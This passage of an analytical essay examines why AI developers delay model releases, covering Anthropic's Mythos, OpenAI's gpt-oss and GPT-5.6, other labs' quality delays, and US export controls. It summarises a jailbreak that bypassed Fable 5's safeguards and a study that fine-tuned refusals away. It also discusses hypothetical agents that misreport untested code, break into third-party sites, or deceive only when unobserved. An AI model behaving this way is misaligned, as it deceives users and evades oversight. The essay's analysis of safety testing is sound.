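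In the passages that journalists quoted, the draft gave the hacking risk as the reason defenders would get the model first, and the running cost as something to fix before everyone else got it. By 7 April the emphasis had changed. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was refusing a public release until it had safeguards to control the model's most dangerous abilities.

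Anthropic may have become more worried as testing continued over those twelve days. It may also have dropped the efficiency condition from its public account because a company about to sell shares would prefer not to draw attention to a chip shortage. Either way, Anthropic is unlikely to have solved the efficiency problem that quickly, so both conditions probably still applied when it announced the restricted release.

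### Where the reports of a shortage came from

That spring, many articles linked the restricted release to compute. They repeat a few claims, each worth tracing to whoever first made it.

OpenAI made its claim in a note to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim reviewed the note and dates it to Wednesday 8 April, after the Mythos announcement. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, compared with its own 1.9, and expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI did not use Anthropic's own figures for these estimates, and it had a strong incentive to make Anthropic look short of chips because the two were competing for investors.

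A quick calculation shows what the estimates would imply. Kim gives Anthropic's annual revenue rate as $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $30 billion in early April. If each dollar of revenue still needed as much compute as in December, Anthropic would have needed

1.4 × 30/9 ≈ 4.7 gigawatts

in April, more than OpenAI expected it to have by the end of the year. This is an upper bound in practice. Anthropic uses some of its capacity for training, which needn't grow with sales, and it could raise prices or run its models more efficiently. OpenAI's estimate is also hard to square with Amodei's plan for tenfold growth, even if newer chips do more work for the same electricity. One of the two companies was probably counting differently, or wrong.

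OpenAI offered no inside knowledge about Mythos itself. Ghaffary reports that its note cited an analysis in which Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, suggested that limited compute may have influenced the restricted release. OpenAI and Thompson therefore count as one source for that claim. In a separate memo, described by the newsletter SavvyMonk, the OpenAI executive Denise Dresser called Anthropic's failure to buy enough compute a "strategic misstep" and said that customers were noticing slower and less reliable service. Customers could check the claim about service for themselves, but it concerns the models Anthropic was already selling.

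The White House story has a similar history. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026) cited Bloomberg. The Bloomberg article, Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (2026), cited an unnamed administration official for the opposition but relied on the Wall Street Journal for the reason. The Journal's unnamed sources said officials feared that Anthropic had too little compute to add users without making Mythos less useful to the government. Three outlets reported this worry about compute, but only the Journal had its own sources for it. The officials may have learned about Anthropic's capacity from the company, or they may have been guessing.

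The Financial Times also linked the restricted release to a lack of compute, citing people with knowledge of the matter. This could be the strongest evidence of the three, because those people might include Anthropic's staff or the firms that rent it chips. But the same story covered Amodei's meeting with the White House chief of staff, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates to 17 April, so some of its sources may have been officials, possibly the same ones who spoke to the Journal. An outsider who doesn't know who the sources were should treat the two newspapers' reports as stronger evidence than one report but weaker than two independent ones.

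### What the denials cover

*Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (Axios, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "compute is not a constraint". The spokesperson was responding to the Journal's report about adding more organisations, which would take far fewer chips than a public release, but people have quoted the remark as a general statement about Mythos.

We can estimate how much extra compute the expansion would have needed. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the organisations defending their systems with Mythos, according to SoftwareReviews' *Anthropic's "The Briefing* (2026). At a rate of $30 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue over nine weeks would be about $5.2 billion. If the first 50 or so organisations spent all their credits in that time, and prices reflect compute equally across models, they would have used about 2% as much compute as paying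 customers. Expanding to 120 organisations would raise that to between 4% and 5%. Anthropic could probably have found the extra chips, so the denial is believable for the expansion. By June the Preview had gone to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

An Anthropic employee made a broader claim in May on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The employee wrote that compute had "not factored into our decision" to give the model only to defenders at first, and linked to a post by Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Because the comment relies on Graham's post, the two count as one denial. Graham is well placed to know about the hacking risk, but someone who plans chip purchases would know more about capacity.

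Amodei also denied that a shortage of computing capacity caused the delay. He knows both the safety and commercial sides of the decision, but he had the most to lose from admitting a shortage shortly before a share sale.

All these denials could be true even if Anthropic lacked the chips for a public release. If its leaders concluded in early April that the model was too dangerous without safeguards, and that building them would take at least two months, they had no need to ask whether they could serve the public in April. Compute would then have played no part in the decision, but the public might still have had to wait for chips if the safeguards had turned out to be unnecessary.

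Amodei also said in the Chang interview that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially, which fits the compute explanation less well. If paying customers were already using every chip, a public Mythos would have displaced other sales, so withholding it would have cost Anthropic much less. His remark makes more sense if Anthropic had some chips to spare, or if Mythos would have earned more per chip than the models it replaced.

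In the same interview, though, Amodei said that a company with enough demand could get its compute, and that it "might just take a month or two". Mythos was restricted for nine weeks, so by his estimate a chip shortage that existed in early April could have lasted for most of that period.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, also doubted that compute was the explanation. A good general argument for his view is that a company short of chips normally rations them by price. Anthropic could have sold Mythos to anyone willing to pay the Preview price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. According to a Hacker News commenter, it was already charging $30 and $150 for a faster version of Opus. A high price would have kept demand down and earned money from every chip. A shortage alone doesn't explain why Anthropic instead refused customers who would have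 paid.

Sceptics can reply that high prices are also risky. Another Hacker News commenter suggested that a public Mythos at a break-even price might have seemed poor value, which would have been embarrassing just before a share sale. This is possible, but it concerns reputation and product quality rather than compute.

OpenAI's behaviour also supports Brundage's side. While it was boasting to investors about its chips, it was preparing to give a similar model to only a small set of companies, according to a source who spoke to Axios. If the company with more compute also planned a limited release, a chip shortage isn't needed to explain one. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because OpenAI may have been copying its rival to look equally responsible.

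### What Fable 5 shows

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but only to selected users, such as companies defending important infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that both were versions of the same underlying model.

This works as a natural experiment. Answering a question takes about the same computing power on either version, so a chip shortage wouldn't explain why Anthropic sold one to everybody and withheld the other. Anthropic must have restricted Mythos 5 for another reason, and the obvious one is that it lacked some of the safeguards. The difference remained in September, when Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to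 vetted partners.

The safeguards don't seem to be a hidden way to save computing capacity either. Fable 5 passes risky requests to Opus 4.8, which presumably uses less computing capacity. But Anthropic told Fortune that at least 95% of sessions use only Fable's answers, so the company saves very little capacity this way.

However, the experiment only covers the period after 9 June. It shows that Anthropic was willing to restrict a model for reasons other than compute, which makes it more plausible that the company did so in April. It doesn't show that the safeguards were the last thing to be ready.

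The price is evidence on the other side. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, as Cabili (2026) reported in *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model*. That is 60% less than the Preview, and brings the price down from five times that of Opus to twice. If prices follow running costs, Anthropic moved from the first row of the worked example to the third, and the model would have overloaded its chips in April but not in June. This is what we would expect if Anthropic had carried out the plan in the leaked draft. The lower price could also mean that Anthropic cut its profit margin, or that it had set the Preview's price high because it wasn't trying to attract customers.

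*Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as updates of Mythos Preview, so the public didn't get exactly the model that Anthropic had withheld in April. Because Anthropic didn't disclose the new version's size or architecture, outsiders can't tell how much of the price cut came from changes to the model and how much from cheaper ways of running it.

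Chips were still scarce when Anthropic launched Fable 5. The company included the model in some subscriptions only until 22 June, after which users might have to buy credits unless capacity allowed an extension, according to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, bringing a Mythos-class model to general use* (2026). Tiny Core Studios' *Claude Fable 5 puts Anthropic's capacity trade-offs in public view* (2026) also noted a clear warning that demand might force limits. We might have learned a lot from what happened on 22 June, but government restrictions led Anthropic to cut off both models that month, as PBS reported, and the twenty days they were unavailable probably included that date.

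The warning can support either side. It confirms that Anthropic couldn't comfortably serve everyone even in June, but Anthropic released the model anyway and managed the shortage with prices and time limits. A similar shortage in April therefore need not have stopped a release, though a much worse one might have.

The safeguards were not quite finished either. Penn told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so the filters would also catch some legitimate scientific and security work. If Anthropic had finished the safeguards weeks earlier, it would have had time to reduce these mistakes. This suggests that it released the model soon after the filters became good enough, which would mean that safety held up the release. But Anthropic might also have had crude filters in April and improved them a little while waiting for the model to become cheaper to serve.

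Some of the filters also protect Anthropic's business by catching attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, known as distillation. A Hacker News commenter had suggested in May that Anthropic was withholding Mythos partly to prevent this. If the distillation filter was the last to be ready, the wait for "safeguards" was partly for commercial reasons.

### Were both reasons at work?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought both safety and compute contributed to the delay. The leaked draft supports this view, because Anthropic gave both reasons privately before it had to defend either. But we still need to know whether Anthropic met the safety or the compute condition last.

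Anthropic had finished training by 26 March and released the public version on 9 June, 63 days after announcing the Preview. If quality and legal problems didn't cause the delay, Anthropic should have either gotten enough computing capacity or met its safety requirements close to 9 June. The public evidence doesn't establish which.

The date when Anthropic had enough compute to release the model also depends on the kind of release. An expensive version that customers pay for by the token needs fewer chips than one included in a monthly subscription, because subscribers can use the model more, up to their limits, without paying more. Anthropic could have had enough chips for a pay-per-token release weeks before it had enough for a subscription release.

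Suppose, with invented dates, that Anthropic had enough chips for an expensive pay-per-token version on 7 April and for a subscription version on 25 May, but the safeguards weren't ready until 9 June. Safety then delayed the release by 63 days for pay-per-token customers and 15 days for subscribers. Now suppose that the safeguards were ready on 25 May, but Anthropic didn't have enough chips for subscribers until 9 June. Safety didn't delay the release for subscribers. Pay-per-token customers waited 48 days for the safeguards and another 15 because Anthropic chose to launch both versions together.

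Ball's view therefore seems partly right. Safety better explains why Anthropic refused to sell Mythos to the public at any price, but limited compute could plausibly have made subscribers wait for at least part of the nine weeks anyway. Safety more likely than not delayed access for some customers, but the available evidence doesn't show that safety caused the full nine-week delay for everyone.

The two reasons may also have been connected, because Fable 5's filters use some compute to check every request. If the filters are large compared with the main model, Anthropic might have had enough chips to run Mythos without filters but not with them.

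Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing a few dated facts:

- When the safeguards first passed the tests that Anthropic required for release.
- What "much more efficient" meant in the draft. Anthropic presumably had a target for the cost of serving the model, and the date on which it reached that target would be close to the compute date.
- How much demand Anthropic expected at different prices. A forecast from March showing that it could serve a pay-per-token version would badly weaken the compute explanation.
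- When the chips rented from xAI began to work, and what Anthropic ran on them. If it used them for Fable 5 as soon as they were available, compute was probably the last obstacle. If they spent weeks serving older models while engineers tested the filters, safety probably was.
- Whether anyone inside proposed an earlier public release with strict usage caps, and why the company rejected it. Worries about hackers would point to safety, and worries about outages would point to compute.

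## Check whether the product was ready

A company with enough chips and adequate safeguards may still hold a model back because it isn't good enough to sell. In the latest-date model, quality is then the last condition to be met. Competitors can change when a model is good enough to sell, because customers compare it with whatever else they can buy.

By March 2026, Meta's model Avocado was behind Google's best public model, and Meta postponed its release. Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* quotes a New York Times report that Avocado beat Google's Gemini 2.5, from March 2025, but not Gemini 3.0, from November 2025. If Meta had finished Avocado by October 2025, before Gemini 3.0 came out, it might have beaten Google's best public model.

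### What a quality delay looks like

In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next flagship model, would arrive in June, but it didn't. On 16 July Bloomberg, citing ten current and former employees, reported that the model's coding had fallen short of internal goals, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Outlook Business reported that Google had changed the training data in late June, but the results still disappointed.

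*Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded several candidates for the new Pro model because they didn't improve enough on Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models. On 3 September, Google's website still listed Gemini 3.5 Pro as "coming soon".

We can't infer much from retraining alone, because a company might also retrain a model to make it safer. The capabilities of the discarded candidates are better evidence. If they were barely more capable than models Google already sold, Google had little reason to fear what criminals could do with them. Limited chip capacity may also have contributed to the delay. Changes to Pro models take more computing capacity than changes to Flash, so Google's teams could try fewer of them at once.

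Staff changes are harder to interpret. Bloomberg's sources said frustrated engineers were leaving Google for Anthropic. They may have wanted to work on stronger models, but people also join Anthropic because of its reputation for caution. An outsider would need to know what the engineers complained about. In this case, they mostly complained that Google was falling behind.

The evidence on Avocado is similar. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* reports that the model trailed its rivals in reasoning, programming and writing in Meta's internal tests. Reuters had its own source for the weak performance, though that person may also have spoken to the New York Times. Meta's AI leaders also discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run Meta's products. A company would be unlikely to seek a stronger model if it thought its own was too powerful to release.

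Elon Musk's xAI gave its reasons openly. In March 2026 Musk said that its model Grok was "currently behind in coding", according to a Next Web report on a wave of departures by senior engineers. He also wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt, Fortune (2026) reported. In November he said that Grok 4.8 had taken longer partly because the company was rewriting its software, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

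The larger Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026 but had not been released by 7 December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article says the rewrite took six to eight months. If it ended around the time Grok 4.8 began reinforcement learning in November, it started between March and May. That is too late to explain much of the missed first-quarter date, though it could explain some of the delay since then. A chip shortage is not an obvious explanation either, because the data centre that trains Grok 5 also supplies Anthropic with about 325,000 Nvidia chips. xAI could presumably have kept some of them if chips were all it lacked.

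Fortune's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) describes how Meta's engineers struggled to improve its largest model substantially. DeepSeek couldn't train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's chips. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025) reports that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use those chips, and that the technical problems were the main reason for the delay. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still couldn't complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

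| Model | Expected | What happened | Reported reason | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Behemoth | June 2025, after an earlier delay | Put off to autumn or later | Too little improvement | Wall Street Journal, May 2025 |
| DeepSeek's R2 | No public date | Still unreleased in mid-August 2025 | Failed training on Huawei chips | Financial Times, August 2025 |
| Meta's Avocado | March 2026 | Put off to May or later | Weaker than leading rivals | New York Times, March 2026 |
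| Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro | June 2026 | Still unreleased on 3 September | Weak coding | Bloomberg, July 2026 |
| xAI's Grok 5 | First quarter of 2026 | Still unreleased on 7 December | Software rewrite, which Musk blamed for Grok 4.8's lateness | Elon Musk, November 2026 |

For every model except Grok 5, the reason for the delay came from unnamed insiders who spoke to a newspaper. Meta never publicly committed to a date for Behemoth, so without a leak nobody outside the company could have been sure it was late.

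Safety wasn't the reported reason for any of these delays. That is some evidence that AI companies don't routinely blame safety when a model disappoints them, though companies that did so successfully wouldn't appear in the table. Companies do have an incentive to blame safety. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 3% of its market value after Bloomberg's report, whereas Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a delay for safety.

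Other models that a company releases during a delay can also help explain it. A week after the Financial Times report, DeepSeek quietly released V3.1, a model optimised for Chinese chips (Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*). DeepSeek was evidently able and willing to release a strong model that month, so the obstacle was probably specific to R2.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

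In summer 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model twice and gave a different reason each time. Anyone would be able to download the model's weights, run it on their own computers and alter it. OpenAI hadn't released a language model this way since GPT-2.

On 10 June Altman wrote that the model would come "later this summer but not June" because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, 2025). He never explained what it was, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Taken at face value, this was a product reason, so OpenAI didn't cite safety for every delay. But the reason was also flattering, and a company might be less willing to admit that its model had a fault.

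On 11 July Altman announced another delay, days before the planned launch. He wrote that OpenAI needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and didn't know how long this would take. He added that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI's Aidan Clark called the model phenomenal but said "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

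Their argument is sound, but it applies to quality as well as safety. If ChatGPT starts giving bad answers, OpenAI can correct it overnight. But an embarrassing fault in an open model would be permanent, because OpenAI can't correct the copies on other people's computers.

Gizmodo (2025) reported two other explanations circulating online. One was that OpenAI had been intimidated by Kimi K2, a powerful open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on the day of Altman's announcement. Yuchen Jin, who posts about AI on X, dismissed that theory and wrote that, from what he had heard, OpenAI had "realized a big issue just before release" for a "frankly absurd" reason he couldn't share. Gizmodo speculated that the launch could slip towards the autumn if OpenAI had to retrain the model.

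The timing of Kimi K2 looks suspicious, but rival models come out often. Suppose that a rival releases a notable open model every two weeks on average, at random times. The share of weeks with at least one such release is then

1 − e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.39

If a rival's release caused the delay, the two would certainly fall in the same week, but there was a 39% chance of that happening anyway. The timing is therefore about 2.5 times as likely if the release caused the delay, which is useful evidence but far from proof. OpenAI's delay and Kimi K2's release fell on the same day, which is a rarer coincidence. But OpenAI would have needed time to test Kimi K2 and decide that its own model compared badly, so we wouldn't especially expect a same-day reaction unless the company knew the release was coming.

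Jin's claim is second-hand and includes no details that others could check. It also doesn't contradict Altman, because the "big issue" could be a safety problem found in testing shortly before the launch.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released the model on 5 August in two sizes, under the name gpt-oss. If the original launch date was a weekday in the week of 14 July, the second delay lasted 18 to 22 days.

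### What the worst-case study tested

Along with the model, OpenAI published a safety paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Developers normally test the version they plan to release, which has learned to refuse dangerous requests. But attackers who have the weights can train the model further to remove the refusals. So the researchers tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible through further training, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

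They imagined an attacker with technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Their work had three parts:

- They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it remained as capable as before.
- For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering questions and gave it specialist data. This included laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
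- For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3, which the public could use but not download, and with open-weight models from China. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could, for example, meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

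In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. It couldn't match human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. It scored below o3 on every hacking test and, like all the models, solved none of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Most of its failures were ordinary, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

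The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the study. Their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might do better. They also didn't fine-tune the rival models, so they underestimated how dangerous those could become. That underestimate makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison, so it doesn't undermine their conclusion that the release added little risk.

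### How far the study supports OpenAI's reason

The study covers what Altman said OpenAI needed to examine. It is difficult to explain as product development, because no customer would buy a version of gpt-oss trained to help with biological weapons. It is good evidence that OpenAI took the danger of releasing the weights seriously.

OpenAI's paper on its worst-case testing is weaker evidence that safety testing caused the July delay. The researchers say they left Kimi K2 out of the SecureBio comparison because it came out after they had finished that analysis. Kimi K2 came out on 11 July, so OpenAI had finished an important part of its worst-case testing by the day Altman asked for more time.

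The study's other comparisons include Kimi K2, so some testing took place during the delay. On 17 July, OpenAI also published the safety report for ChatGPT Agent, a model it treated as having reached the High level in biology. The researchers wrote that this made it especially important to test gpt-oss in that field. But the study gives no dates for most of the experiments, and running the existing tests on a few new rival models might have taken days rather than weeks.

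The study's researchers ran all their evaluations on a "near-final" version with capabilities similar to the released one. If they used the same version throughout, it already existed when SecureBio's tests ended, before the delay, so OpenAI is unlikely to have rebuilt the model from scratch in July. OpenAI could still have repeated some of the last stage of training to fix a fault. Outsiders can't check by comparing the July and August versions because OpenAI released only one of them.

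More safety training would have done little to stop a determined attacker, since the researchers removed the refusals with little trouble. Halving some of the biology data used in pretraining had no substantial effect either. The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore rested mainly on its limited abilities. OpenAI could sensibly have spent three weeks checking those abilities and then released the model almost unchanged, so the lack of a visible safety improvement in August doesn't count against its explanation.

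Kimi K2's release on 11 July could also have given OpenAI a stronger commercial reason to delay gpt-oss and a slightly weaker safety reason. It raised the standard that gpt-oss had to meet as a product. But the researchers gave extra weight to how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download, and by that measure a strong new open model made releasing gpt-oss easier to justify. The researchers warn against relying too much on this measure, because a series of releases could each add a little danger and together add a lot.

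Safety work probably took up at least part of the delay, but fixing a technical fault could have taken up the same three weeks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level. The most useful missing fact is when the group reached that conclusion. If it was in early August, safety may well have determined the release date. If the group had already reached it by 11 July, OpenAI would need to explain what the additional tests were for.

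### When a poor product is also unsafe

Whether safety and quality conflict depends on the kind of danger. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, it feared the model was too good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, although Anthropic had withheld Mythos for a similar reason in April. A quality problem can't easily explain such a delay, because customers such as security firms would pay for the same ability.

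Safety and commercial reasons are much harder to separate when a model deceives its users or ignores their instructions. A coding assistant might claim to have tested a program it never ran. The customer gets broken software, and the company learns that it can't rely on the model's reports of its own work. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) welcomed OpenAI's July delay if it would prevent failures like Grok's recent "meltdown", in which it posted antisemitic messages, or Google's search summaries telling people to eat rocks. Those failures were harmful and also made the products look bad.

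A single fault can delay a model for both safety and commercial reasons, since either would be enough to make the company fix it. You can find out which would prevail in a conflict by looking for cases where the best product and the safest one differ.

It helps to first ask who would be harmed if the model were released without the delay. If a customer asks an AI agent to collect some data and the agent breaks into another company's website to get it, the customer may be happy with the result, at least until it causes legal trouble. A company that delays the agent to prevent this is protecting someone other than its customer, or protecting itself from a lawsuit. If the agent instead deletes the customer's own files, commercial reasons are enough to explain the delay.

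It also helps to know how much usefulness the company gave up for the fix. Here are two versions of an agent, with invented results for 1,000 tasks:

| Version | Tasks failed | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 20 |
| Cautious | 200 | 1 |

The cautious version fails 100 more tasks and takes 19 fewer unauthorised actions. It is the better product only if each unauthorised action harms customers more than about five failed tasks do (100/19 ≈ 5.3). If these actions mostly affect other people, so that customers barely notice them, a company that waits for the cautious version is giving up product quality for safety or legal protection.

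OpenAI described this kind of trade-off when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it didn't publish figures like those in the table. Outsiders could use such figures to judge whether customers' preferences alone would have given OpenAI reason to wait.

Rare failures matter more for safety than for sales. A model that does something terrible once in 100,000 conversations might satisfy nearly every customer, and its average test scores would barely show the problem. If trial customers like a model and the company delays it over a failure most of them will never see, safety is the more likely reason. If the delay ends as soon as the model beats a rival on coding tests, a quality problem seems more likely.

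The most demanding test is whether the company checks that a fix has removed the problem rather than hidden it. If it trains a model not to deceive people, the model may become honest, or it may learn to deceive them only when they are unlikely to notice. Users would stop complaining in either case, so a company concerned only with quality could then release the model. A company worried about safety would need to keep looking for deception, for example by giving the model chances to cheat on tasks that don't look like tests, and to keep delaying the release if it still found some.

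## Check for legal and government pressure

A company may have a safe, finished model and enough chips to run it, and still hold it back because a government objects or because its lawyers expect trouble. Some kinds of legal pressure leave much better evidence than others:

| Pressure | Evidence it usually leaves | Why an outsider might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct order | A dated letter or rule, a named official, sometimes a lawsuit | The government may send the letter privately |
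| Informal request | Leaks, anonymous officials, a phrase in the company's announcement | Nobody has to write it down, and both sides may call the result voluntary |
| Fear of liability | New terms of use, warnings to investors | No official has acted yet, and legal advice is confidential |
| Rule in one territory | The model launches in some countries and not in others | The company may withhold the model everywhere because it can't separate its users |

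In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models and, less than two weeks later, asked OpenAI to limit another.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, showed officials a report of a jailbreak, in which its researchers had got past some of the safeguards.

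On Friday morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new release. The Anthropic source said the government then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a formal directive, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script to detect the cutoff and lost access at 9:59 p.m.

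Anthropic kept the models available when officials asked it to withdraw them, then removed them within five hours of receiving an order. This is close to a real-life test of whether it would have removed them without the order. We know about the refused request only from unnamed people, but they include both an administration official who spoke to Axios and the source at Anthropic. The two sides disagreed about almost everything else, so their agreement on this point is fairly good evidence.

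The models came back on 1 July, 19 days after they disappeared. Some people count 20 days because they include both the first and last day, and others count 18 because they stop at 30 June, when the government lifted the controls.

### Did Anthropic have a choice?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department claimed two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the department applied it to foreigners from every country.

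Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had issued opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the new position, that access might transfer some of the technology because foreign companies can train their own models on Claude's answers. The essay counters that export rules treat ordinary software more leniently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

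Anthropic might therefore have won in court. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. But Anthropic would have risked penalties by disobeying during a case, so its compliance doesn't suggest that it secretly welcomed the order. It publicly called the order a misunderstanding and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws.

### What brought the models back

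Officials gave different accounts of what would end the restriction. On 12 June, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Later accounts focused on the jailbreak. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said Anthropic's first changes didn't satisfy the National Security Agency or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Anthropic made further fixes, and agency heads gradually approved them.

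Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous. In one case, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

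Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and later models, and report malicious activity, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

The ending fits both the legal and the safety rows of the earlier prediction table, because the government gave permission after the company improved a safeguard. To separate the two, an outsider would need to know when the new filter first worked. If it was ready on 20 June, approval and negotiation took up the last ten days before the government lifted the controls, whereas if Anthropic finished it on 29 June, most of the time went to engineering.

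A sceptic could also reasonably suspect that the government was punishing a company it disliked. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of Claude, and a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness.

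But the day after the order, an official also said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. The government then restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, when OpenAI had a model of about that level. A grudge is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, although it may have affected how harshly officials treated Anthropic. The order kept the models off the market whatever the officials' motive was.

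### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June Altman told staff that OpenAI would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, according to people who spoke to The Information. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed the request to the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

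OpenAI confirmed this two days later in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request" and that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies got access, all approved by the government. On 7 July OpenAI announced that everyone else would get the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

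However, OpenAI gave its own safety reason in the same announcement. GPT-5.6 had not reached the critical cyber-risk level in OpenAI's rules, but the company wrote that tests can't capture every way people might use a model. It gave this uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a "phased release". It also planned to use the preview to check whether its filters blocked too much legitimate work.

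So OpenAI might have staggered the launch without being asked. The request delayed the full release by 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June, but by only six if it would have run a one-week preview anyway. OpenAI's launch plan from before the request would show which is right, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

The choice of users suggests that the government had a real effect. OpenAI already had a programme for security specialists it trusted, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Some members may have got into the preview, but they needed a separate invitation, according to an OpenAI help page. If the company had been limiting the model purely by its own safety standards, we would expect these specialists to be among the first to get access.

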